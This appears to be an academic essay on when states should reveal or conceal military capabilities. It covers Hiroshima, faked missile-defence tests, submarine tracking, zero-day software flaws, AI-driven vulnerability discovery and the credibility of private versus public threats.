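The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and Truman announced that the weapon was an atomic bomb. Japanese military leaders sent investigators to check his claim, including Yoshio Nishina, a physicist who had led Japan's own atomic research. He reached the city on 8 August and confirmed it. Even after the bomb had destroyed most of Hiroshima, the government relied on a specialist to identify the weapon.

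Some leaders then questioned how many bombs there were. Admiral Toyoda, the chief of the naval staff, argued that the United States could not have many and that world opinion might stop it from using more. He was right about the number, because after Hiroshima the Americans had one bomb left, which they dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August. That attack proved that there had been more than one bomb, but not that there was a third. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the next one to be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August.

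Marcus McDilda, a captured American fighter pilot who knew nothing about the bomb, falsely said under torture that the United States had a hundred atomic bombs and would soon attack Tokyo. The war minister, General Anami, repeated this to the cabinet on 9 August. Whether or not he believed it, he continued to oppose surrender on the terms offered.

The table compares what Japan's leaders could have learned from the warning, the proposed demonstration and the two attacks.

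| Signal | Does the bomb exist? | What would it do to a city? | How many are there? | Would the United States use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potsdam declaration | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Little beyond what the firebombing had shown |
| Explosion on a barren island | Strong evidence, if experts could take measurements | An estimate from the size of the blast | No evidence of a second | Little evidence, and perhaps a sign of reluctance |
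| Hiroshima | Proof, after an investigation | Proof | No evidence of a second | Proof |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Proof | Proof | Two, both already used | Proof |

A demonstration on an island could have shown almost as well as Hiroshima did that the bomb existed. The United States also had less need than usual to prove it was willing to use the weapon, because it was already destroying Japanese cities. But the demonstration would not have shown a city destroyed by one aircraft. It would also have left Japan as unsure as Hiroshima did about how many bombs the United States had.

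The way Japan came to surrender makes it doubtful that one harmless explosion would have been enough. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day. Even after news of the invasion and both bombs, the six members of Japan's Supreme War Council split evenly over the terms of surrender, and the emperor had to break the deadlock. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to his decision. Lewis points out that the submarine blockade, more than a year of heavy bombing and the collapse of Japan's strategic position had already made defeat certain. It is therefore hard to credit the surrender to the bombs alone, and harder to believe that a demonstration of the same weapon would have produced it.

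But 1945 is a poor guide to what a state with more bombs could do. The United States had two and was trying to end a total war. A state with fifty could explode one on an island and have forty-nine left, then answer doubts about its stock by exploding another the next day. It might also be demanding much less than unconditional surrender, in which case it would not need to frighten its opponent as much.

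The bombings also had an audience in Moscow. Brodie wrote that Hiroshima at once gave the Russians an intense desire to copy the bomb, and ensured that its use against them could never come as a complete surprise. An arms race followed, as Franck's committee had feared. A demonstration before representatives of all the United Nations would have revealed the bomb's existence to the Russians just as surely. It could have slowed the race only through the trust that the committee hoped to win.

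### Staged tests and measured tests

Unlike the honest demonstration that Franck's committee proposed, one that the US Army prepared in the early 1980s might have been dishonest. In its Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tested an interceptor four times between February 1983 and June 1984. The interceptor was designed to destroy an incoming missile warhead by colliding with it. It missed in the first three tests, and the Army reported that it hit and destroyed its target in the fourth.

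In August 1993 four former Reagan administration officials told the *New York Times* that the successful test had been a fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* relayed their claim that the deception misled Congress and helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars countering the American programme. The Independent quoted one source as saying that the programme's managers were desperate for a hit because another failure would have lost them hundreds of millions of dollars in congressional funding. If so, they had a reason to exaggerate that was unrelated to the Soviet Union.

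Congress asked its audit agency, the GAO, to investigate. The GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union by making near misses look like hits. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test, and the plan had not affected the results of the first two. Records of the fourth test showed that the interceptor had found the target with its own infrared sensor, without help from a homing beacon, and had destroyed it by colliding with it. But the Army had made the target easier to see in infrared without telling Congress. The auditors considered the change to the target reasonable, given the doubts about how well the sensor would perform.

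Mahnken instead writes that the plan to blow up the target remained in place for all of the first three tests, but that the testers never set off the charge because the interceptors passed too far away. The auditors worked from the test records, so their version of the sequence is probably more reliable. On either account, the Army could fake a hit only if the interceptor passed close to the target, so the deception required some real capability.

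How much the tests influenced Moscow is uncertain. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who said his leaders were convinced that America's great technical potential "had scored again". Dobrynin was describing the reaction to Reagan's missile-defence plan and to American technology in general, so this is not evidence that the Homing Overlay tests convinced anyone. According to Mahnken, the Pentagon gave up the deception partly because two misses had made the system hard to present as reliable, and partly because it feared that the Soviets would discover the bluff and lose respect for American technology. A rival that uncovers one staged test has reason to think bluffers succeed more often than it had assumed, so it will learn less from the next honest test.

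A demonstration is harder to fake when outsiders can measure the result. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, left radioactive debris that American aircraft collected, and Truman announced the explosion before Moscow did. Brodie thought the Soviet Union lost nothing by not announcing it first. Truman's announcement may even have been more convincing than a Soviet one, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's success.

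Anti-satellite tests offer similar evidence. On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile. The Chinese government did not confirm the test until 23 January, but the United States had already detected the debris and disclosed the test. American trackers eventually catalogued more than 3,000 pieces. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army supplied the interceptor, the target and the account of what happened. China also supplied the missile and the target, but other countries could confirm for themselves that the satellite had broken up.

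Even so, the test showed rivals only part of what China could do. An old satellite on a predictable orbit is an easier target than one that can manoeuvre, and a single hit did not show how many missiles China had. The debris that made the test convincing also endangered other countries' satellites for years. When India destroyed one of its own satellites in March 2019, foreign radars could still detect the fragments, but India had chosen a target only about 300 kilometres up so that most of them would soon fall out of orbit.

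## Capabilities that lose their value when shown

The day after China destroyed its own weather satellite, it could have fired the same kind of missile at another satellite. A secret way into a rival's computers is different, because the rival can close it after learning how it works. Such a capability is perishable, meaning it loses much of its value once the rival knows enough to counter it.

Austin Long explained in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an episode of the journal International Security's podcast, that almost every military operation gains something from surprise. But a capability that exploits a weakness in the enemy's systems may become worthless as soon as the enemy repairs that weakness. These perishable capabilities are therefore the hardest cases for the premise that a capability keeps enough of its value after being shown.

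Green and Long quote Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who announced in 2016 that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". This formula leaves open which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

### What the owner can afford to lose

*Conceal or Reveal?* uses two variables to predict whether a capability's owner will conceal or reveal it. The first is uniqueness, or whether the owner has other ways of doing the same thing. The second is the adversary's responsiveness, or how well the adversary can counter the capability after learning about it. Brodie's rule against revealing easily countered devices covered only responsiveness.

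| | The rival can respond quickly | The rival can respond only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has no substitute | Conceal | Uncertain |
| The owner has substitutes | Uncertain | Reveal |

Green and Long give a Cold War example of such a capability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including the control of nuclear forces. It might have been decisive in a war, but the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily once they knew about them, so the United States kept the programme secret. Even so, the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear forces by the mid-1980s.

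In the opposite case, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983. The Americans had other ways to listen. To prevent further interception, the Soviets would have needed to make expensive changes to their procedures and encryption, which their powerful air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist.

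Both variables affect the yielding rule through *D*, the harm that the owner can still threaten. In the worked example, *D* started at 50, and the demonstration succeeded as long as *D* stayed above about 43. If the secret accounts for 5 of the 50 and ordinary weapons for the rest, the owner can lose the secret completely and still make the rival comply. If the secret accounts for 30, the demonstration works only if the rival has to decide before it can build a defence.

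Secrecy also reduces a capability's value. American war games sometimes include secret weapons, and players are told only that the weapons exist and will work. One organiser called them "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know a weapon only in this way will struggle to plan around it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon so secret that nobody practises with it under realistic conditions may perform worse in battle than its owner expects. A fair assessment therefore compares the value a capability loses when shown with the value it loses when kept secret.

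### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Green and Long tested their argument on the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Early Cold War missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to patrol fairly close to American shores. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking them. Washington believed that the submarines' movements would give it early warning of a major war, and it had few other ways to get one. It also expected that the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily, for example by building quieter submarines. For these two reasons, it kept the capability secret.

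The Soviets found out anyway from John Walker, who ran a spy ring inside the US Navy. They built missiles with much longer ranges and kept the submarines that carried them near home, where other Soviet forces could protect them. The Americans took years to recover part of what they had lost.

Walker's betrayal may not have been the only cause of the Soviet retreat. Holmes attributes it to better missiles and improving Western tracking, and thinks it suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence. The Soviets might eventually have pulled their submarines back even without a spy.

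By the 1980s the Americans could again threaten the submarines, and this time they talked about it. They had become confident that the Soviets could not easily build truly quiet submarines, however much they learned about American methods. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial power and convince them it was too high to climb.

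American officials indicated in public that they expected to be able to find Soviet submarines, but did not reveal what sensors they would use. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, collected their statements from 1970 to 1985 for the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Navy. In 1982 the director of naval intelligence, Sumner Shapiro, said that more of the Soviet Union's new Typhoon submarines could stay in home waters instead of entering the Atlantic and Pacific, where opposing forces could more easily find and destroy them. A later director, John Butts, told Congress that another class of submarine became more vulnerable to American forces when it patrolled further forward.

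In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, went further and wrote that in a conventional war American forces would destroy Soviet missile submarines to shift the nuclear balance.

Long judges the disclosures of the 1980s fairly effective. But the memorandum that accompanied Perse's study argued that Watkins's article had almost certainly not surprised Moscow, because the Soviets had expected such attacks for years. They had probably taken whatever precautions they could, so a new American statement was unlikely to change their plans much. The memorandum inferred this from American statements rather than Soviet records. Even so, its argument weakens the case as evidence that public signalling works. Watkins mainly announced an intention. Moscow had learned about the capability from Walker, whose information was much harder to dismiss than Watkins's article.

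### Showing the effect and hiding the method

The submarine statements separated a capability from the equipment behind it, and other owners can do the same. Holmes thinks that a state should make this separation. It might let a rival see that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile, its sensors and its fire control.

Deception can help a state convince a rival that a capability works without revealing how. Green and Long describe an apparent American success with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, a set of documents that exposed most of the KGB's spying on Western technology. The Americans allegedly used it to work out what the Soviets wanted to know and to feed them false answers. They wanted Moscow to conclude that stealth was real without understanding it well enough to defeat it. In 1988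 the CIA reported that Soviet knowledge of stealth might help focus Soviet research, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

The absence of a Soviet counter by 1988 is only weak evidence that the deception worked. American intelligence had not expected one so soon, so the Soviets might have lacked one by then even with accurate information. A rival that detects false details may also start to doubt the capability itself, a risk that withholding details does not create. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove some claims about a secret without revealing it, which would avoid this risk.

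A rival may also copy a capability instead of countering it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) is an exchange about the danger that technology will spread, in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog respond to an article by Green and Long, who then reply. Green and Long's framework can account for part of this problem, since copying is one kind of response and some rivals copy slowly. It is harder to apply to third countries. The owner may judge correctly that its main rival will respond too slowly to matter, but a public demonstration also informs every other state that is watching. A private warning limits the audience, at least until the recipient tells others.

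### Revealing a secret in a crisis

Green and Long expect revealing a capability to be useful mainly in peacetime. In the International Security interview, Long says that in a war for survival the owner will use what it has. In a crisis, he sees the same danger as Lewis did, that a rival may back down, repair the weakness and renew its claim two years later. He therefore thinks revealing a capability in a crisis has limited use unless the owner can lock in its gains.

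Gains from disclosure are easier to keep in peacetime competition. If a disclosure persuades a rival to spend ten years building the wrong submarines, the rival cannot recover the time or money by repairing a weakness.

Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic about revealing capabilities in a crisis. Their model includes two reasons to do so besides "reveal to substitute", which requires a large military advantage. "Reveal to reduce risk" applies when the two sides are about equally strong and the challenger's leaders are gambling, perhaps because they fear losing power at home. The defender shows a hidden capability to make them reconsider the odds. "Reveal to compensate" applies to a state that has lost standing in another war, like Russia in Ukraine.

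The logic of compensation can also work in reverse. If Chinese leaders judge the United States by its difficulties with drones in the Middle East, they will think less of American power and see little need to reveal capabilities of their own. If they judge it by its help in blunting Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, they have more reason to reveal a capability that might keep the United States out of a crisis over Taiwan.

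Jensen and colleagues rely mostly on hypothetical crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, which illustrate their model without testing it. Revealing a capability to reduce risk also requires the rival's leaders to recalculate calmly, and leaders who are gambling to avoid a loss may be the least likely to do so. Even when they do, Jensen and colleagues expect the revelation only to give the two sides time to negotiate. This is compatible with Long's objection, since the time is useful only if they settle the dispute before the rival has a countermeasure.

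### Why a strong state may hide its strength

An owner that thinks war is likely has another reason to stay silent. In the autumn of 1950, the American government had to decide whether to pursue the defeated North Korean army across the 38th parallel. It judged that China would stay out, partly because it saw no costly preparations. China had not sent large numbers of troops across the Yalu River, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy.

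By late November China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, but American commanders thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. The Chinese soldiers marched over mountain roads and camouflaged themselves and their animals by day. If a unit had to move in daylight, every man had to freeze when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who did not. The Chinese counterattack shattered the American-led offensive.

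Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain because China had wanted to deter the advance, and a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the Americans to stop further south. Slantchev argues in *Feigning Weakness* that China had contradictory aims. It wanted the Americans to think it strong while they were deciding whether to advance, but weak if they advanced anyway. An army on open display might have been an easy target for American aircraft.

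Slantchev models this dilemma. A state that may be strong or weak demands a share of a disputed prize. Its rival either accepts the demand or goes to war, and can mobilise further before fighting. The extra mobilisation is worthwhile only against a strong opponent, so a strong state that ends up fighting does better if its rival thinks it is weak.

In an invented example, the prize is worth 100. A strong state has a 90 per cent chance of beating an unprepared rival and a 70 per cent chance of beating a prepared one. A weak state's chances are 30 and 25 per cent. War costs each side 5, and mobilising costs the rival another 8. The rival then gains by mobilising only if it thinks its opponent is more than 20 per cent likely to be strong.

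In one equilibrium of this game, a strong state chooses between two demands:

| Demand | Who makes it | Chance that the rival fights | Is the rival prepared? | Strong state's expected gain from war | Strong state's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | Only a strong state | 94% | Yes | 65 | 66 |
| 47 | A weak state always, a strong state sometimes | 50% | No | 85 | 66 |

A strong state that makes the large demand proves its strength, but almost always ends up at war with a rival that is ready. If it makes the small demand instead, it gives up 36 in bargaining in return for a good chance of fighting an unprepared enemy. The two demands are worth the same to it on average, so a strong state sometimes asks for less than its strength would justify.

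Because strong states sometimes pretend to be weak, an observer should infer less from modest behaviour. Suppose the rival initially thinks the state is 30 per cent likely to be strong. In this equilibrium, a strong state makes the small demand about 58 per cent of the time and a weak one always makes it. The likelihood ratio is 0.58, so seeing the small demand lowers the rival's estimate from 30 to 20 per cent. If strong states never pretended, the estimate would fall to zero. Similarly, the more often owners of a secret weapon keep quiet, the weaker silence is as evidence that a state doesn't have one.

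In the model, a strong state feigns weakness less often when surprise would give it a larger advantage, because its rival also sees the danger and mobilises on weaker suspicion. An owner gains less from keeping a capability secret when its rival routinely prepares for the worst.

Korea is only a partial match for a secret capability. The Americans knew China had a large army but were mistaken about where it was and whether it would fight. Some historians also think China's leaders wanted the war, in which case they had no dilemma. But Slantchev argues that the mechanism applies wherever making a threat may provoke a response that makes carrying it out less effective. He uses it to explain secret defensive alliances, which deter nobody but may leave an attacker unprepared for a second army. The mechanism fits a perishable capability even better.

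### Naming a software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the developers do not know about and so have not patched. Once they know, they may need to change only a few lines of code and distribute an update. Lindsay and Gartzke, in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, contrast such capabilities with nuclear weapons, which states can mostly advertise. States usually have to hide their cyber capabilities because a rival that learns of them can patch or reconfigure its systems. Offensive cyber operations are therefore "better used than threatened", while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons.

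The argument that showing can replace using may fail for most cyber weapons, and it fails most clearly when the owner has to name the flaw. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that after a real attack, the victim has to detect the attack, find the flaw, take the weapon apart to learn how to recognise it, and then write and install a patch. Until the victim finishes, the attacker can strike other targets or even the same one again, and a stealthy weapon lengthens the delay. A warning that names the flaw leaves the victim with only the patch to write and install, so it can make the weapon useless sooner than an attack would.

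An owner that shows only the effect of a capability can keep more of its value. It might leave a harmless file on a computer that the rival thought was secure. The rival would know that someone had got in, but would still have to find out how. But the rival might also disconnect the computer, which would protect it even if the rival never found the flaw.

War on the Rocks' *Swaggering in Cyberspace* proposes that a challenger deliberately give up a software flaw instead of attacking. The challenger privately sends the rival's leaders its demands and the details of a flaw they had not found. It may even tell them where to find the faulty code or a logic bomb, a piece of hidden malicious code that it has already planted. The challenger can no longer rely on that flaw, but *Swaggering in Cyberspace* argues that the rival can be reasonably sure that the flaws the challenger has kept secret are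 at least as damaging.

The inference makes sense if the challenger has other flaws, since it would normally give up one of the less valuable ones. But a challenger with only one flaw could send the same message. Having nothing left to use if the target refused might discourage this bluff, but wouldn't rule it out. The target has to guess whether the challenger has more flaws, as Japan's leaders had to guess after Hiroshima whether the United States had more bombs.

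### A stock of flaws and a source of them

The more easily an owner can find new flaws, the less it loses by showing one. Showing a flaw reduces the owner's stock by one, but whatever finds the flaws, such as a team of experts or an AI system that searches code, remains as productive as before.

If an owner finds *f* usable flaws a month in a rival's systems, and each lasts *L* months on average before someone patches it, the owner's stock settles at about *f* × *L* flaws. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human team finds one flaw every six months and each lasts a year. The team then holds about two flaws. Losing one by revealing it halves the stock, and the team needs about six months to find another.

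An AI system that finds ten flaws a month, with the same average life, gives its owner a stock of about 120. The owner can replace a lost flaw in about three days. It could reveal ten to answer doubts about whether it had more, and still hold 110. In Green and Long's terms, the system makes each flaw less unique and therefore safer to reveal.

A source of flaws also needs a different kind of proof, because the owner might have found a single flaw by luck or bought it. Several new flaws in unrelated programs, found within a few days, would be harder to explain without a productive source. An owner that really has such a source can best bear losing the flaws it reveals, since a bluffer would soon run out.

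The advantage shrinks when defenders run similar systems on their own software. Defenders patch flaws that the owner already holds, which lowers *L*, and leave fewer to discover, which lowers *f*. If *L* fell from twelve months to one and *f* from ten a month to two, the owner's stock would fall from 120 to about two. The loss would depend on how many of the same flaws both systems find, and if they found mostly different ones, the owner would keep most of its stock.

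The spread of technology therefore threatens a flaw-finding system more than it threatened American submarine tracking. Soviet submarines would still have been noisy even if the Soviet navy had matched American sonar, whereas a defender that copies a flaw-finding system can use it both to attack and to find its own flaws so it can fix them. Revealing that such a system exists may also encourage rivals to build one, even if the owner keeps secret all the flaws it has found.

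But defenders also have to repair the weaknesses they find, and some systems take far longer to change than software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up research, the United States may be unable to modify such systems fast enough to keep ahead of new ways to defeat them, and credible modifications may not exist. Anyone who found such a weakness in a rival's system could show it and lose little for years, because the rival would need that long to remove it.

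## What a private warning can carry

A private warning may be a bare claim or include evidence. The sender may also prove the claim by producing a harmless effect on the rival's own systems.

Suppose a state tells its rival privately that it can get into the rival's air-defence network. If it says nothing else, the rival has nothing to check. If it encloses a document copied from the network, the rival can confirm that it is genuine, but a spy in the defence ministry could also have copied it. The state might instead announce that a harmless file will appear on a particular server in the network at noon on Tuesday. When the file appears, the rival's own technicians can examine it without having to trust anything the sender gave them.

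The table compares the bare claim from the earlier worked example with the two better-supported messages. The figures are again invented, and the rival again starts out 20 per cent sure.

| Private message | Capable states that would send it | Bluffers that could and would send it | Likelihood ratio | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
| Claim with a copied document | 60% | 6% | 10 | 71% |
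| Harmless file, announced in advance | 60% | 1% | 60 | 94% |

The more convincing messages are also riskier to send. Either the document or the file reveals which network the rival should search. The rival may also take the file for the first stage of an attack, because an intruder that can write a harmless file can often do something worse.

### Why secrecy seems to weaken a threat

The usual argument against private threats is that they create few audience costs, because a leader who bluffs in private can back down without voters finding out.

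Public threats do not always prevent bluffing either. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a challenger that does not know whether a defender is willing to fight. If the defender's penalty for backing down, its audience cost, is large, an unwilling defender either makes no threat or commits itself to fighting. If the penalty is small, the unwilling defender copies the willing one's threat and retreats when challenged. The challenger knows this, so it sometimes tests the threat, which leads to war if the defender is willing to fight. In the model, small audience costs therefore lead to more wars than signals whose costs the defender bears at the outset.

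The penalty for retreating may have to be very large to stop a bluff. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a successful bluff gains the defender 40 and that bluffs succeed 70 per cent of the time. The average gain is then 28 per bluff, before counting any penalty. Since the defender has to retreat in only the other 30 per cent of cases, it will bluff unless the penalty for each retreat is more than about 93. Sawada and colleagues note that the evidence for audience costs large enough to commit a leader is thinner than the evidence that audience costs exist. If audience costs are usually small, a leader gives up less credibility by speaking in private than the standard theory implies.

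### Letting the rival give way quietly

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, accepts that private threats are less credible than public ones but argues that they can be just as effective, because they are easier to give in to. A leader who yields to a public ultimatum looks weak at home, but can present a concession to a secret threat as a free choice. In the yielding rule, privacy may lower *r*, the chance that the owner carries out its threat, but it also lowers *C*, what the target loses by complying.

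The earlier worked example shows how the two effects can balance. After a demonstration that gave nothing away, the rival expected to lose 34.6 by refusing and 30 by complying. Suppose a public demand would add 10 in humiliation. The rival would then lose 40 by complying, so it would refuse. A private demand removes the humiliation, which brings the loss from complying back to 30. Even if the chance that the owner follows through falls from 100 to 90 per cent, the rival still expects to lose about 31 by refusing, so it complies.

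Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let the British government know privately that he was ready to impose the American line by force if a joint tribunal failed to settle the matter. The tribunal's British member then sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians. Britain had given way without appearing to yield to an ultimatum. But it also wanted American friendship, so it might have conceded without the threat.

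Privacy helps a rival only if the rival can hide what it has conceded. A government can quietly drop a plan to attack, but if it withdraws an army, its citizens will ask why the troops are coming home.

### When private words are informative

In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied in confidence that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had made no public commitment and spent nothing. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria, and a Russian diplomat later said that his government had abandoned the idea of war because of Bismarck's warning.

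Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, attributes Russia's reaction to the risk Germany had taken. An offended Russia might have allied with France, Germany's main enemy. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk, so the reply was evidence that Germany cared a great deal.

In Fearon's model of cheap talk, a state can only gain by seeming tough, so every state claims to be tough. Trager's model gives the threatened state more choices. It can arm, find allies or strike first, and any of these may leave the sender worse off than if it had said nothing. Suppose a private threat is equally likely to make the target back off or to drive it into a hostile alliance that leaves the sender worse off by 20. A sender that values the disputed issue at 60 expects to gain 30 and lose 10, so it makes the threat. A sender that values the issue at 10 expects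 to gain 5 and lose 10, so it keeps quiet. Sending the message does the sender no harm in itself, but the risk of how the target will react if it believes the threat deters senders that care little about the issue. The target can therefore infer from a threat that the sender cares more.

The same risk can keep a state from giving a warning it would act on. Like the strong states in Slantchev's model, it may prefer to catch its rival unprepared. Trager finds that this can lead to wars that an honest message would have prevented.

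Trager also discusses the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that states avoid private bluffs because a state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed next time. He agrees that reputation matters but doubts that it explains the 1876 case, when German leaders worried less about being caught in a bluff than about what Russia would do if it believed them.

### Covert acts as messages

A state can also send a private message by acting in secret. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, argue that leaders have used covert operations to convey their intentions, and give Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an example. Their main case studies are the American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan.

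O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, summarises their argument that a rival might take a covert operation seriously because the sender has spent resources it cannot recover, risked escalation by the other side, and exposed its leader to possible scandal at home. She objects that open intervention would involve more of each, so choosing secrecy may signal weak commitment. By her count, the United States tried to change foreign regimes covertly 66 times during the Cold War and openly only 6 times. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, American leaders understood that an invasion was more likely to succeed but thought the stakes too low to justify one.

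Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that when a leader could not have acted openly, rivals should compare a covert operation with doing nothing, and by that standard it shows determination. But a rival may find it hard to tell a leader who cannot act openly from one who does not care enough to. The rival may also not realise that the operation was meant as a message. Network intrusions are especially ambiguous, because the same hidden code could be meant to spy, to prepare for sabotage or to send a message by being found.

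O'Rourke's main objection is weaker when the doubt is about the sender's capability. A successful secret operation shows that the sender could carry it out, even if it was willing to risk little.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) searched more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 for evidence of how officials react to private statements. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, twice issued ultimatums over the Western powers' presence there. US officials had to judge whether he would use force.

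The study compares three kinds of Soviet and East German signal with the concern they caused. For private statements, Katagiri and Min collected 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American missions in Bonn, Moscow and Berlin. For public statements, they used 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases. For actions, they used *New York Times* reports, which yielded 91 hostile events. These included the building of the Berlin Wall, but 81 of them involved the detention or delay of military convoys and other transports. To measure concern, they gathered 3,726 White House documents and looked for when American officials worried about Soviet resolve.

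They split the documents into 300-word passages and classified about 1,900 by hand, by whether each expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin or a perception of such willingness. They then trained a statistical model to classify the rest, and tested whether Soviet signals in a given week were associated with more White House documents expressing worry. The table gives the estimated long-run effect of one more signal, as a percentage of the average weekly number of such documents. It counts only statements by senior Soviet officials as signals. The last column controls for American elections, other disputes between the superpowers and the change of president in 1961.

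| One additional signal | Effect without controls | Effect with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 14.9% | 11.6% |
| Private threat | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Public threat | 1.8% | 2.8% |

Actions rank first, private statements second and public statements last. Under a theory based on audience costs, public statements would rank above private ones. Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to noise. Officials had thousands of public statements to read, many written for other audiences, and Soviet threats varied more in public than in private.

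A public signal can be misread because it has more than one audience. During the Yom Kippur War in 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve to the Soviet Union. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled, and concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. They could not have explained a private message this way, because the American public would not have seen it.

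The ranking is less certain than it looks. Katagiri and Min infer influence from timing, so a cable and a memorandum expressing worry in the same week might both be reactions to something else. Once they add controls, the margins of error for all three kinds of signal overlap, so the finding that private messages had some effect is better supported than the finding that they had more effect than public ones.

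A survey experiment in *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* points the other way. In it, 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both public and private threats made the country seem more resolute, public threats slightly more so. Both results may be right, because the respondents read a clear description of a single threat, while White House officials had to pick the threats out of a stream of other messages.

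### From willingness to ability

All of this research is mainly about resolve. Katagiri and Min note that American officials understood Soviet capabilities much better than Soviet intentions, because weapons were easier to spy on. With a software flaw or an unreleased AI model, a rival may know less about the capability than about the owner's intentions. The rival could then learn more from a private message about the capability, but would have less information to check it against.

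Kurizaki's argument applies almost unchanged to signals of capability, because it concerns what the rival loses by giving way. Audience costs matter less if the sender has evidence to offer, because a document copied from the rival's network is as hard to forge for a private warning as for a public one.

Trager's mechanism depends on how the rival responds to a claim of capability. If the likely response is an arms race or an attack, a state without the weapon has good reason not to claim it, since it would have nothing to defend itself with. If the likely response is a software patch, the incentive is reversed, because the patch would remove a real owner's capability but take nothing from a bluffer. Bluffers may then be more willing than owners to make the claim. If 40 per cent of bluffers but only 30 per cent of owners would make it, the ratio of owners to bluffers is 0.75, and hearing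 the claim should lower a rival's belief that the state has the capability from 20 to about 16 per cent. A bare private claim of a perishable capability may therefore make the rival less likely to believe it.

Sawada and colleagues propose an adaptable remedy for doubts about resolve. In their model, the defender commits to a signalling rule before it learns how much a dispute will matter to it. A law or an automated system then turns its actual resolve into a visible action. The defender can still back down, but it cannot fake the signal, so even an action that imposes little burden is informative. If the defender is usually resolved, the least burdensome rule is to act only when it is unresolved, so inaction indicates resolve.

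A government or an AI company could make a similar commitment about capability by promising, before it tests a new model, to report every result above a fixed level to a named recipient. A report would then be more believable, and silence would suggest that the model had scored below that level. The recipient would need a way to check that the sender had kept the promise. If the capability were perishable, the sender would also have to make the promise before knowing whether it had a secret worth keeping.

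### Warnings about cyberattacks

In 2016 the Obama administration privately told Moscow several times to stop interfering in the American presidential election. President Obama raised it with President Putin at a summit in China that September, and later said he had told Putin to "cut it out" or face serious consequences. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* also lists warnings from the secretary of state, the director of the CIA and the national security adviser, as well as the use of a cyber hotline between the two countries.

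Senior officials told the committee that the warnings had worked and that Russia did little or nothing more after receiving them. But the committee found that Russia kept releasing stolen emails, running covert social media campaigns and penetrating state voting infrastructure until election day. It concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russian activity. This uncertainty is hard to avoid, because Russia might have dropped plans for something worse.

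Moscow had good reason to doubt that the United States would retaliate, and more proof of American hacking skill would not have removed that doubt, because Moscow already had little reason to question the country's ability. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the administration did not have a full range of responses ready, and that officials feared appearing partisan and worried that public warnings would themselves damage confidence in the election. Richard Burr, the committee's Republican chairman, accused them of "paralysis of analysis" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Releases Bipartisan Report on Obama Admin Response*, 2020).

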